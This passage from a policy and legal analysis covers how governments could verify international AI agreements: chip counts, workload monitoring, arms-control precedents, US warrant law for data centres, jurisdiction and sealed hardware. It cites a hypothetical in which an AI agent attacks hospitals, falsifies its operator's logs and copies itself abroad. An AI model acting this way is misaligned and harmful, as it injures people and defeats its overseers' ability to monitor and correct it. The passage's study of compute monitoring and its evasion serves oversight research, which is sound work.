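The sixth step shows how complete the register has to be. If inspectors could account for 95% of the work at a site with 60,000 chips, the missing 5% would equal the work of 3,000 chips running continuously. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale computing as the work of thousands of chips over several months, so a 5% gap could hide the kind of project that inspectors were there to find. The owner might say that those chips were idle, which is plausible because data centres seldom run at full power. Inspectors would therefore also want a power meter that the owner couldn't adjust.

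Most of this equipment doesn't exist in a form that rival governments would trust, and there is no neutral data centre. Some recent AI chips can produce signed statements about the code they run, but Baker and colleagues expect existing versions to be hackable. The procedure also has to allow for mismatches that don't come from cheating, because a model given the same input twice may produce slightly different results.

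Inspectors could avoid handling the code if they could recognise training from outside measurements. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart think a government would accept training that ran 20% slower if the change made it look like serving a model to users.

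One proposal is to let an inspector read the code once, while a meter records the power that the approved job draws. Afterwards the inspector would need only the meter, and would investigate if the pattern changed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) pursues a related idea with current sensors on an Nvidia H200. It cites a set of recordings in which training was hidden inside declared serving, the case inspectors would most need to catch. A method that worked on one GPU in a laboratory would still have to work on thousands in a data centre whose operator has a reason to interfere.

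| Step | Possible with existing equipment | Needs new devices or facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Registers of chips and their locations | None |
| Chip count | Serial numbers; signed replies from chips that support them | Chips whose keys a government couldn't extract |
| Movement between visits | Cameras, seals and guarded gates | None, though the parties must agree on the equipment |
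| Network limits | Slow switches and inspected cables | Possibly, if training methods change |
| Sampling of work | Reading code and logs, if the owner allows it | Trusted sensors or network devices; a neutral data centre |

### What four reports think is possible now

Wasil, Scher, Baker and Harack and their co-authors all study how governments could check compliance with an international agreement on AI, but they divide the problem differently.

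Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods and group them by the cooperation each needs. A government can use satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records without the other country's consent. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require the host country's permission. Making chips that can be tracked and that report forbidden uses would require an agreement on how chips are made.

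Scher and Thiergart start with particular goals, such as locating chips, and estimate how long each tool for meeting them would take to develop. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each meant to be able to verify an agreement on its own. One uses features inside the chips, another uses devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and a third uses sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Harack and colleagues ask which types of agreement governments could verify today.

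| Report | Usable now or soon | Has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Satellite images, whistleblowers, customs and financial records; inspections, once somebody sets the standards | Chip tracking and self-reporting chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Registers, visits, chip counts and cameras, within a year | Secure chip features and trusted data centres |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Chip features, network devices and sensors that a government couldn't get around |
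| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources; with limits, agreements to share knowledge or chips | Rules on what data centres compute, which may take up to five years of serious effort |

They broadly agree that inspectors can count chips now, if allowed in, but can't yet reliably check what a hostile government's chips are computing. Even Wasil and colleagues, who give inspections the widest range of tasks, note that visits would probably detect forbidden training only if the chips kept activity logs.

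This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem because the reports are not independent. Miles Brundage is an author of both the Baker and Harack reports, Aaron Scher also contributed to the Harack report, and Wasil and colleagues thank Mauricio Baker for some of their ideas. The reports also rely mostly on literature and expert opinion. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations, asking them to point out errors or answer narrow technical questions. Such interviews are a useful check on a design but can't show how it would perform against a real cheat. The Baker report is a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review.

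Baker and colleagues treat a whistleblower programme as a full layer of verification that could, if it worked well, catch violations of every kind, but Harack and colleagues think personnel-based checks are too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone. Their reliability probably depends on the size of the violation. A secret training run on thousands of chips would involve many engineers, any of whom might talk, whereas a handful of loyal people could run a finished model on a few servers.

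Estimates of how soon new devices could be ready also differ. Harack and colleagues say that developers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months. Their estimate includes simpler devices, such as monitors in network equipment, but they acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of installing those at scale are unknown. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop a secure processor that sits beside each chip, and another year to produce the processors and fit them to existing chips. The longer estimate seems safer for planning, since each government would also have to make sure that the other hadn't hidden a back door in the devices.

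### Declared and undeclared sites

Every step so far begins with an address that the owner has supplied. If the inspectors find the declared 60,000 chips there, they have confirmed the owner's count for that building, but they still don't know whether the owner left another building out of the declaration.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors have to check that the owner described the work truthfully and that the work followed the rules. For undeclared computing, they have to rule out both hidden work at known data centres and data centres that nobody has reported. A government that wanted to cheat would choose the method that inspectors checked for least well, so perfect inspections of declared sites would encourage it to build undeclared ones.

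The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which Avellar cites as one reason the agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. After that failure, the agency began considering a wide range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities.

Searching directly for hidden data centres is unlikely to work, because a developer could split a training run among sites too small to stand out. Scher and Thiergart think a determined government could easily afford the extra 30% it would cost to spread a training run on 100,000 GPUs over twenty sites of 5,000 each.

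Inspectors would follow the chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could start from the number produced and subtract every chip they find. Suppose a country has received a million AI chips and inspectors confirm 980,000 at declared sites. The other 20,000 could fill four hidden sites of 5,000 chips each, or they could be in transit, in storage or broken. If the production figure was right, inspectors would know the largest amount of computing that could be hidden, though not where to look for it.

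A country could hide chips by claiming that they had broken. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a country with a million chips would discard about 4,500 a year, nearly enough for one of the hidden sites that worry Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors would therefore have to see the failed chips before accepting such a claim.

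This method also can't account for chips made in a secret plant or shipped before anyone kept records. Inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find these. Their reports might reveal a hidden site, but a lack of reports would not prove that none existed.

### Lessons from arms control

Arms-control agreements offer several models for inspections, including routine visits. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year for specific tasks such as counting the warheads on a missile. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) begins a routine visit to a chemical plant with a tour, then agrees a plan, inspects the equipment and reviews the records. The frequency and length of its visits depend on how dangerous the chemicals are.

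Wasil and colleagues describe how the Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, in which inspectors can go to a site at short notice because of a suspected violation.

Inspectors can also stay permanently. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies this to AI, with continuous on-site checks of how declared data centres use their chips. It points out that American slaughterhouses already can't operate without a government inspector present.

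In any of these arrangements, the owner may want to keep some things hidden. Managed access lets inspectors check a claim under agreed limits. For example, they might see enough to rule out a forbidden training run without learning what the permitted work was. Openness and security conflict more sharply for AI than for missiles, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model itself.

What an inspection can establish depends on how much notice the owner gets. Suppose the owner of the 60,000-chip site has ten crews, and each can disconnect a rack of 72 GPUs and load it onto a truck in four hours. The number of crews and the four hours are guesses, but they give a rough idea of how quickly the owner could remove chips.

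| Notice | GPUs removed | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | None in full racks | 0% |
| One day | 4,320 | 7% |
| Five days | 21,600 | 36% |

A chip count is still fairly reliable if the owner gets two hours' notice of the inspection. With a day's notice, the owner could remove almost enough chips for another 5,000-GPU site, though the empty floor and disconnected coolant pipes would be hard to explain, and a camera at the gate would record the trucks.

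Short notice does much less to protect evidence of what the chips were computing. An operator can switch from a training run to a permitted job in minutes, and can copy a one-terabyte model to another site and delete the original well within two hours. An operator who paused forbidden work for two five-day inspections a year would lose less than 3% of the year's computing time. To find out what ran last week, inspectors need a record made at the time by a recorder outside the owner's control. A surprise visit can then check that nobody has tampered with the recorder.

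### Inspections triggered by anomalies

Challenge inspections also have a political weakness. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal published by Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that governments don't request such inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. If inspections required a formal accusation, a protected country could cheat openly.

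One study examined a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties nearly always inspected each other. Treaties among many countries used inspectors from an international organisation 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-country treaties. Those organisations also relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries that inspected each other directly.

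They therefore propose a new international body with a permanent monitoring network, which would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, and any measurements that companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites, and member countries could still request other visits. But an unusual pattern in the computing data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

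This would remove one obstacle, but the proposal, which came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, doesn't settle what would count as an anomaly. If sudden changes in power triggered inspections, inspectors would have gone to every data centre that dropped off the Virginia grid in July 2026 because of a faulty cable joint. A less sensitive trigger would miss a cheat who changed the load gradually. Governments unwilling to accuse an ally could also protect it by arguing for a high threshold when the rules were written.

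Staffing would limit how many alarms the new body could investigate. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. The IAEA carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, but it recruits from fields with fewer private-sector alternatives. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the two agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The new body might need such engineers to judge whether a strange power reading came from a faulty cooling pump or a disguised training run, though not to count chips or check seals.

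## Authority to enter: who may lawfully open a locked facility

An inspector who arrives at a data centre at short notice still needs permission to enter. In the United States, the main limit on officials is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and protects business premises as well as homes. The Supreme Court developed its inspection rules in cases about a plumbing company, a junkyard and a group of motels, so officials who wanted to inspect an AI data centre would have to apply those rules to a very different kind of building.

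### Entering, having permission, and examining

The rights to enter a server hall, open its cabinets, copy its data and take equipment away are separate. A locksmith can open the door, but that doesn't give anyone permission to go inside. A cleaner may enter the hall every night and still have no right to open a cabinet. An official with a warrant to count chips could open the cabinets, but couldn't copy a model's weights from the servers. The right to take equipment doesn't always include the right to search it. Police, for example, sometimes have the right to hold a phone before they have the right to search it.

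| Source of permission | Who gives it | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Whoever controls the space | Whatever that person agrees to | The person can refuse or change their mind |
| Contract | The parties, in advance | The checks that the contract describes | A refusal leads to a lawsuit or lost business, not forced entry |
| Licence condition | The business, in return for its licence | The inspections that the licensing rules describe | Courts may strike down a condition that goes too far |
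| Warrant | A judge | A search of a named place for named things | Officials need a legal basis and some time |
| Emergency | The law, because of the facts at that moment | Only what the emergency requires | Officials may have to justify the entry in court afterwards |
| Treaty | The state where the site is | The inspections that the states agreed | The host state may still need a law that binds private owners |

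Most inspections probably rely on consent. The operator of a colocation building can let officials into the corridors and show them its own records, but a landlord generally can't consent to a search of a tenant's locked space. If the tenant has gone bankrupt, officials may first have to find out who controls the equipment, as discussed in the section on unmanaged hardware.

A contract can require a customer to admit the seller's staff. If a customer refused to let Nvidia check chips after delivery, Nvidia could sue or stop supplying the customer, but its staff couldn't force their way in.

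Governments can make inspection a condition of a licence, within limits. A Kansas law requires certain licensed animal businesses to make their premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. In a case about that law, the Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, revived a claim that the state couldn't make owners give up their Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence, according to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the owners were right.

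### The plumbing company

On 11 September 1975, an inspector from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) visited an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The company had come up in OSHA's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether the inspector had a search warrant, learned that he didn't, and refused to let him into the employees' area.

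In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that a federal statute violated the Fourth Amendment by allowing OSHA inspectors to enter any workplace under the agency's authority without a warrant. But the Court made the warrant easy to get. Police in a criminal investigation must show a judge evidence that a search will probably uncover a crime, while an agency seeking a routine inspection need only show that it chose the business under a reasonable plan based on neutral criteria.

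Suppose Congress told an agency to visit every data centre above 100 megawatts once a year, along with a tenth of the smaller ones, chosen by lot. The agency could get a warrant for any site selected under the plan, even without reason to suspect the owner. Without such a law, the agency would have no legal basis for the plan. OSHA could inspect a data centre today to check that technicians work safely around high-voltage equipment, but that wouldn't entitle its inspectors to find out what the servers were computing.

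The three dissenting justices thought routine inspections were reasonable without a warrant, and objected to issuing warrants without evidence of a violation. The majority replied that a warrant limits the inspector's discretion over whom to search and tells the owner what the inspector may look at. Those limits could be useful even if judges approve nearly every request. The Court added that they matter especially where documents are involved, and it rejected OSHA's view that inspectors could go through a wide range of company records without a warrant. The limits could matter more than the permission to enter at a data centre, where the same server may hold maintenance logs and a model worth billions of dollars.

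OSHA also argued that an owner could hide violations while the inspector went to get a warrant. The Court replied that the agency could ask a judge for one without telling the owner and then come back unannounced. The second visit would usually be soon enough to count the chips, but not to catch a training run that the operator stopped as soon as the inspector left. An agency that wants to inspect the computation should therefore get its warrant before the first visit. In its 1972 manual, OSHA told inspectors to do this when they expected a refusal.

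On 30 December 1975, nearly four months after the inspector's first visit, a court ordered Barlow to admit the inspector, and he refused again. A panel of three judges ruled in his favour a year later, and the Supreme Court decided the case in May 1978. Much of this delay arose because the case raised a new legal question, and a judge can issue an ordinary warrant much faster. But the first data-centre owner to challenge an AI inspection law would also raise new questions, and might keep inspectors out for just as long.

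### The junkyard and the motels

Some businesses have less protection from searches. At about noon on 17 November 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. New York required businesses that dismantled vehicles to have a licence, keep a record of their vehicles and parts, and show the record and the vehicles to any police officer who asked during business hours. Burger said he had neither the licence nor the record. The officers copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, checked them against a police computer, and found that some of the vehicles were stolen. An inspector who copied serial numbers from GPUs and compared them with export records would be doing much the same thing.

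The police had no warrant, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the inspection by six votes to three. The Court held that owners in a "closely regulated" industry can expect less privacy, so officials may inspect without a warrant if the scheme meets three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to the regulatory scheme.
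3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it tells owners that inspections will happen and limits their time, place and scope.

It didn't matter that police officers carried out the inspection, or that they might find evidence of other crimes. The officers at Burger's yard also found a wheelchair and a walker that had been in a stolen vehicle.

Los Angeles tried to use the same exception for hotels. The city required them to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, keep the information for 90 days, and show it to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could be arrested on the spot and jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the requirement to show the records on demand. It said that a business must have an opportunity for "precompliance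 review", in which a neutral person examines an official's demand before the business faces a penalty for refusing.

The Court described how this could work:

1. The officer issues an administrative subpoena, which is usually a simple form. The officer doesn't need evidence of a violation.
2. The operator hands over the records or asks for a review.
3. If the operator objects, a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative law judge, decides whether the demand is valid.
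4. If the officer reasonably suspects that someone will alter the records in the meantime, the officer can guard them until the hearing.

Officers could also get a warrant without notifying the hotel, or search without one in an emergency. The Court did not change the hotel's duty to keep the records.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models capable of assisting cyberattacks. The reports would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. A colocation operator's customer records are in some ways like a hotel's guest register. Under the reasoning in *Patel*, the government could therefore probably require the operator to record the same kinds of details, but would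 have to let a neutral person consider the operator's objection before punishing it for refusing to hand them over.

### Could AI data centres be closely regulated?

In *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated in the previous 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It found that all four posed a clear and significant risk to the public and that hotels did not. The Court rejected Los Angeles's argument that licensing and sanitary rules made hotels closely regulated, because many ordinary businesses face similar rules.

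The same difficulty applies to data centres. They need building permits, air permits for their generators and safe working conditions, but so do factories. Most data centres do work that few people would call dangerous, such as processing payments or storing photographs. Criminals can rent servers, but the Court wasn't persuaded by the same argument about hotel rooms.

A narrower category would have a better chance. Congress could require a licence for sites with more than a certain number of AI chips, make their operators report their largest training runs, and schedule regular inspections. Supporters could then argue that what these sites could produce posed a special risk, and that anyone who set one up knew the rules. Opponents could reply that the risk comes from a few models, not the hardware, and that scientists use the same chips to study the weather.

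The AI hardware industry's newness would not rule out warrantless inspections. The U.S. Supreme Court has allowed them at automobile junkyards, which were also fairly new, though it saw junkyards as a branch of the older trade in junk and second-hand goods. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court upheld warrantless inspections of stone quarries, which had no long tradition of regulation. It said that the pervasiveness and regularity of the regulation ultimately mattered more than its age.

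| Question | Junkyards (*Burger*) | Hotels (*Patel*) | Large AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the industry closely regulated? | Yes | No | Probably not under present rules |
| Is there a substantial government interest? | Yes, reducing car theft | The Court assumed so | Probably, if the law names a specific danger |
| Are inspections without a warrant necessary? | Yes | No, because officers could get a surprise warrant | Doubtful for counting chips; a stronger case for checking current work |
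| Does the statute limit officers' discretion? | Yes | No, officers could choose any hotel at any time | Depends on how Congress writes it |

A statute couldn't meet the first test just by authorising inspections, since every inspection law would then create its own exception. It would need a wider set of rules around it, and Congress has begun to consider some. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes two bills from Senator Mark Warner that together would create the first federal requirement for access to frontier AI models before release, as well as new taxes, disclosure duties and enforcement for AI data centres. These are only proposals. The White House's June 2026 executive order on AI relies on voluntary testing arrangements, which depend on the developers' consent.

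Lower courts have applied the exception more broadly than the Supreme Court. Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026) reports that lawyers challenging one inspection rule complain that courts have extended the exception to pharmacies, day-care centres, fisheries and jewellers. But in the Kansas case, the appeals court did not apply the exception. It stressed that the industry had no long tradition of regulation and that the law didn't clearly warn owners to expect unannounced inspections without a warrant.

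The Supreme Court might also take a different view now. The Court decided *Patel* by one vote, and three of the five justices in the majority, Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer, have since left. A state inspection law would also have to satisfy the state's constitution. New York's courts rejected the *New York v. Burger* exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992).

For now, planning inspections around warrants would be legally much safer for an agency than relying on the exception to the warrant requirement. The agency would lose little by using warrants, because an inspection warrant requires no evidence against the owner.

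### What counts as an emergency

Officials can enter any kind of business without a warrant in an emergency. Courts generally ask whether the officials had good reason to believe that they couldn't wait for a judge. At a data centre, officials would have to show that an AI system was causing serious harm or about to do so, that it was running in that building, and that the harm would happen, or evidence would disappear, before they could get a warrant.

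The second of these is probably the hardest. Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Patel*, pointed out that smugglers had used motels as prisons for migrants. The majority replied that it was hard to imagine a more urgent situation, and that officers did not need the city's ordinance to enter. In a case like that, the victim is inside the room, but the victims of an AI agent may be in a hospital a thousand miles from the servers, with only network records connecting them to the building.

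Those records may be misleading. In the colocation scenario from Colgan and colleagues, the agent that breaks into hospitals also falsifies its own company's logs, so the company would tell an investigator that nothing was wrong. The hospital's records might lead to an internet address at the colocation building, which could have a hundred tenants. This evidence might justify entering the building to find the right rack, but would hardly justify opening all the racks.

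The third condition is harder to meet than it used to be, because many states let officers apply for a warrant by telephone. If a judge can respond within an hour, officers have to explain why they could not wait that long. Evidence that an AI agent was copying itself to other sites could justify not waiting, but a general fear that advanced AI might be dangerous would not.

Officers may also be able to preserve evidence while they wait. In *Patel*, the Court said that an officer could guard a hotel register until a hearing, and it cited cases that allowed police to hold a phone while they sought a warrant. But guarding a server in person doesn't protect its data, because an engineer can delete it from another city. The police would have to disconnect the server from the network, which would also cut off the people using it. A judge might accept this as a short-term measure if the server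 belonged to a single suspect, but the police would need a much better reason if it also handled a hospital's appointments. The power to order the system itself to stop raises different questions, which the section on shutdown covers.

### Looking from outside

In *Barlow's*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a government inspector doesn't need a warrant to observe what the public can observe. This probably covers the chillers on a roof visible from the road, and there is a good argument that it covers satellite images anyone can buy. The Court also said that employees are free to report what they see at work, although their presence doesn't entitle officials to follow them inside. A technician could therefore tell an agency that a hall contained undeclared GPUs, and the agency could use the information to get a warrant.

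That principle doesn't settle how courts should treat a sensor that detects things a passer-by can't. A thermal image from orbit might show only that a building is warm, but an electricity meter that takes readings every second might reveal whether the chips inside are training a model. The comparison with looking over a fence becomes weaker as a measurement reveals more about activity indoors.

For records, the question is whether customers keep any right to privacy in information another company holds. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records of his account. If that rule applied to all digital records, a cloud provider's files would have almost no protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, the Court limited the rule in 2018 in *Carpenter v. United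 States*, which concerned records of a mobile phone's past locations. In June 2026 the Court went further, ruling that a geofence warrant, which police use to demand smartphone users' location data, is a search (Quinlan, 2026, *High Court Remands Geofencing Cases In Wake Of New Rules*).

These cases concern people's movements, which can reveal much about their private lives. A list of the GPUs a company rented is less personal, so a court might treat it more like a bank record. However, the cases make it less safe to assume that officials can obtain any record just because a cloud provider holds it.

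A case about tracking lobster boats is closer to the proposals for tracking chips. Frank Thompson, a fisherman in Maine, challenged a rule that made him carry a GPS device reporting his boat's position every minute, even when he wasn't fishing. A federal appeals court upheld the rule under the closely regulated exception. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Frank Thompson, Petitioner v. Carl Wilson* (2026) dates that decision to 18 November 2025. AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman* reports that the Supreme Court refused on 5 October 2026 to hear his appeal, which allows tracking of about 1,200 fishermen in Maine. The refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place but doesn't mean the Supreme Court agrees with it.

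Thompson lost because courts regard fishing as a closely regulated industry. If a law required location software on every AI chip in the United States, the government couldn't count on the same argument. It could argue instead that tracking a GPU bolted into a rack reveals nothing about anyone's private life, unlike tracking a boat that its owner might also use for family outings. The Chip Security Act avoids much of this problem because it concerns chips sent abroad, where the Fourth Amendment gives foreign companies little protection, and because exporters already need a licence.

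### Reading the customer's data

A cloud provider may be able to open the cabinet without being entitled to read what its customers store there. Lu thinks the government can probably require providers to report measurements such as how much computing power a customer used and for how long. But Lu argues that forcing a provider to hand over a customer's own code, training data and models may be an unconstitutional search, especially if the customer encrypted them.

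The argument depends partly on what customers have done to protect their data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt it, and customers of Amazon and Microsoft can keep the keys. A customer who does this has a better claim to privacy than one who leaves readable files on a rented server. Lu also concludes that whether customers give up their rights by accepting a provider's terms of service depends on how clear and specific the terms are. A vague sentence about cooperating with the authorities might not be enough.

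The government might not avoid the Fourth Amendment by making the provider examine the data. The amendment restricts the government and not private companies, but Lu argues that a court could treat a provider as the government's agent if the provider had no reason of its own to look. A provider that scans for malware to protect its network has such a reason, but one that reads training code only because a regulator told it to probably doesn't.

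If a provider cannot read the data, the government might order it to build a decryption tool. Lu argues that this would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because writing software is a form of expression and the government would be compelling it. This is the more speculative part of the argument. A provider could say that it was being forced to break its promises to customers, but a court might see the tool as equipment, like a lock that a building inspector requires.

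Under these limits, an inspection law could let officials demand the number of chips, their serial numbers and the hours each customer used them, with fairly little legal risk. To check whether a declared training run was the real one, officials would need either a warrant or the customer's consent to examine the code and data, or a method that verifies the claim without revealing them.

### When several states have a claim

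A warrant from an American judge doesn't authorise anyone to enter a building in Malaysia, but the United States and other countries may have a legal claim over what happens there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two principles of international law that support such claims. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over conduct on its territory or with substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has authority over its own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad.

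Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia, and a customer's AI agent uses it to attack banks in Germany. All three countries can claim jurisdiction, but their powers differ.

| Country | Basis of its claim | What it can do itself | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The building is on its territory | Enter the site, seize servers, keep foreign officials out | Compel people abroad to give up passwords |
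| United States | The operator is an American company | Order the company to produce records or close an account, and punish it at home | Send inspectors into the building |
| Germany | The attack has effects on its territory | Investigate at the banks and prosecute suspects it can reach | Enter the site or command its staff |

Even if the operator agreed to a search, American inspectors would normally need Malaysia's permission to conduct it there, and a company can't give that permission on the state's behalf. Malaysia could also forbid the company to send the records abroad. The company's managers would then have to break either Malaysian or American law, and they might obey whichever government could harm them more.

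An exporting country can also get inspectors in by making their visits a condition of selling the chips. This works best before delivery, when the buyer has most to lose by refusing. The host state can still turn the officials away at the border or insist on sending its own instead. The exporting country can then refuse further licences, but the chips already in the building will keep working.

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often the operator's nationality gives a foreign state a claim. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with about $360 billion of investment.

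| | Share of all projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in projects with reported AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| American operator | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese operator | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other identified operator | About 22% | 11% | 19% |
| No identified operator | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Excluding projects with no identified operator, those run by American companies account for about three-quarters of the investment. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are rough. The figures use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, the data end in the third quarter of 2024, and public sources probably understate China's share.

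Another difficulty is that the dataset counts as operators both companies that run a building and companies that provide cloud services in it. Its list of American operators includes both Equinix, a colocation company, and Amazon. An American order might lead a colocation company to open a door, or a cloud provider to close an account. The combined count therefore shows how often the United States could give an order, but is less informative about what the recipient could do.

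Richardson and colleagues similarly argue that a government's claim becomes control only if the state can enforce it, the company cooperates, and international agreements don't stand in the way. The United States and China have both passed laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. Other governments have responded by trying to build their own data centres. India's policy, for example, stresses keeping them within the country. Indian police can enter a data centre in India, but if a foreign company runs it, a foreign government may still have influence over the people who hold the passwords.

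### Opening one rack

To see how the rules apply, suppose that the AI agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario is running in a locked rack in a Virginia colocation building, and that one of the hospitals it attacked has called the police.

Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime, so if the police have enough evidence, they can ask for an ordinary criminal warrant and don't need an AI law. They start with the hospital's network records, which lead to an internet address at the building. The operator's customer records show which tenant uses the address and which rack the tenant rents. The operator may hand these records over voluntarily, and if it doesn't, the police can subpoena them.

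The police then have to decide what the warrant should cover. A warrant for the whole building would expose every other tenant's data, and a judge would probably refuse it. A warrant for the rack alone might miss a storage server that the tenant keeps in another room. The police should therefore ask the operator for a plan of the tenant's equipment before they apply. They also need to list what they want to seize, including disks, logs and copies of the model, because permission to enter the room doesn't automatically cover all of these.

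Once the officers show the warrant, the night manager can unlock the room without the tenant's agreement. But if the officers call the tenant first, its staff may accidentally alert the agent, which has access to the company's accounts. The officers would do better to arrive unannounced with a specialist who can disconnect the rack's network cables and copy the servers' memory before anyone turns the servers off.

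Even then, they may be unable to read the equipment they are entitled to search, because the disks are encrypted. The tenant's logs are also suspect, because the agent has been falsifying them. The building operator's network and power records would be more useful, since the agent had no obvious way to change them. Those records could show when the rack was busy and where it sent data.

If those records show a large transfer to a data centre in Malaysia, the Virginia warrant does not apply there. The police can ask the Malaysian authorities to act, which may take months through the usual channels. If an American company runs the Malaysian site, a US court might order it to preserve the customer's data in the meantime. If the operator is Malaysian, the police will have to wait for Malaysia to decide.

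## Sealed hardware: systems built to keep people out

Sealed hardware has a known keeper, but a physical or cryptographic barrier stops outsiders from examining it. Companies set up these barriers to protect model weights from theft. As in the Virginia example, police who have a warrant and the key to the room may still be unable to read the server inside.

### Barriers and keepers

A machine can have a barrier without a keeper, or a keeper without a barrier.

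| | Responsible keeper | No responsible keeper |
|---|---|---|
| **Barrier** | Guarded laboratory site | Abandoned locked server room |
| **No barrier** | Server in an open university office, with an administrator | Exposed home server that its owner has forgotten |

An official who can't get into the guarded laboratory at least knows whom to ask, and a court can punish a keeper who refuses a lawful order. A locksmith could open the abandoned server room in minutes, but there might be nobody left who knew the passwords or what the machines were for. The exposed home server accepts connections from anyone on the internet. If its owner still checked on it, it would belong in the left-hand column. (The section on unmanaged hardware deals with the right-hand column.)

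### Four kinds of seal

The most familiar way to seal hardware is with guards and locked doors. An owner can also use a tamper-evident enclosure, which is a box or label that people can't open without leaving visible damage. Other options are to put the hardware somewhere hard to reach, such as the seabed, or to encrypt the data so that only someone with the key can read it.

| Seal | Who can open it | What opening destroys | Does opening leave a trace? |
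|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded premises | Whoever the guards admit, or police using force | Usually nothing | Yes, if the guards keep an honest log |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Anyone with tools | The seal, and in some designs the chip | Yes, unless somebody forges a new seal |
| Remote placement | Anyone with the right ship or spacecraft | Often the controlled environment inside | Usually, because the expedition is hard to hide |
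| Encryption | Whoever holds the key | Nothing | Often not |

Police can't break encryption that uses a well-chosen key the way they can break down a door, but a thief who copies the key can decrypt a stolen copy of the weights without leaving any mark on the original. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, recommends that the most secure sites have no backup method for recovering keys. If the keeper of such a site deleted the only key, no one could recover the data, even under a court order.

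Some enclosures do more than record an intrusion. Scher and Thiergart describe one that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. This protects secrets better than a sticker, but false alarms would be expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand went off by accident each year, a site with 60,000 chips would lose 60 of them. Baker and colleagues list the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems researchers still have to solve.

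### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit. But a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and anyone who controls the server can then copy the data. Confidential computing reduces this risk by confining the decrypted data to a protected part of the hardware. For an AI model, it works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and gives other people a way to check the chip's signatures.
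2. When the chip starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the list of fingerprints. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The model's owner, who may be in another country, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.
5. If they match, the owner sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only that chip can use it.
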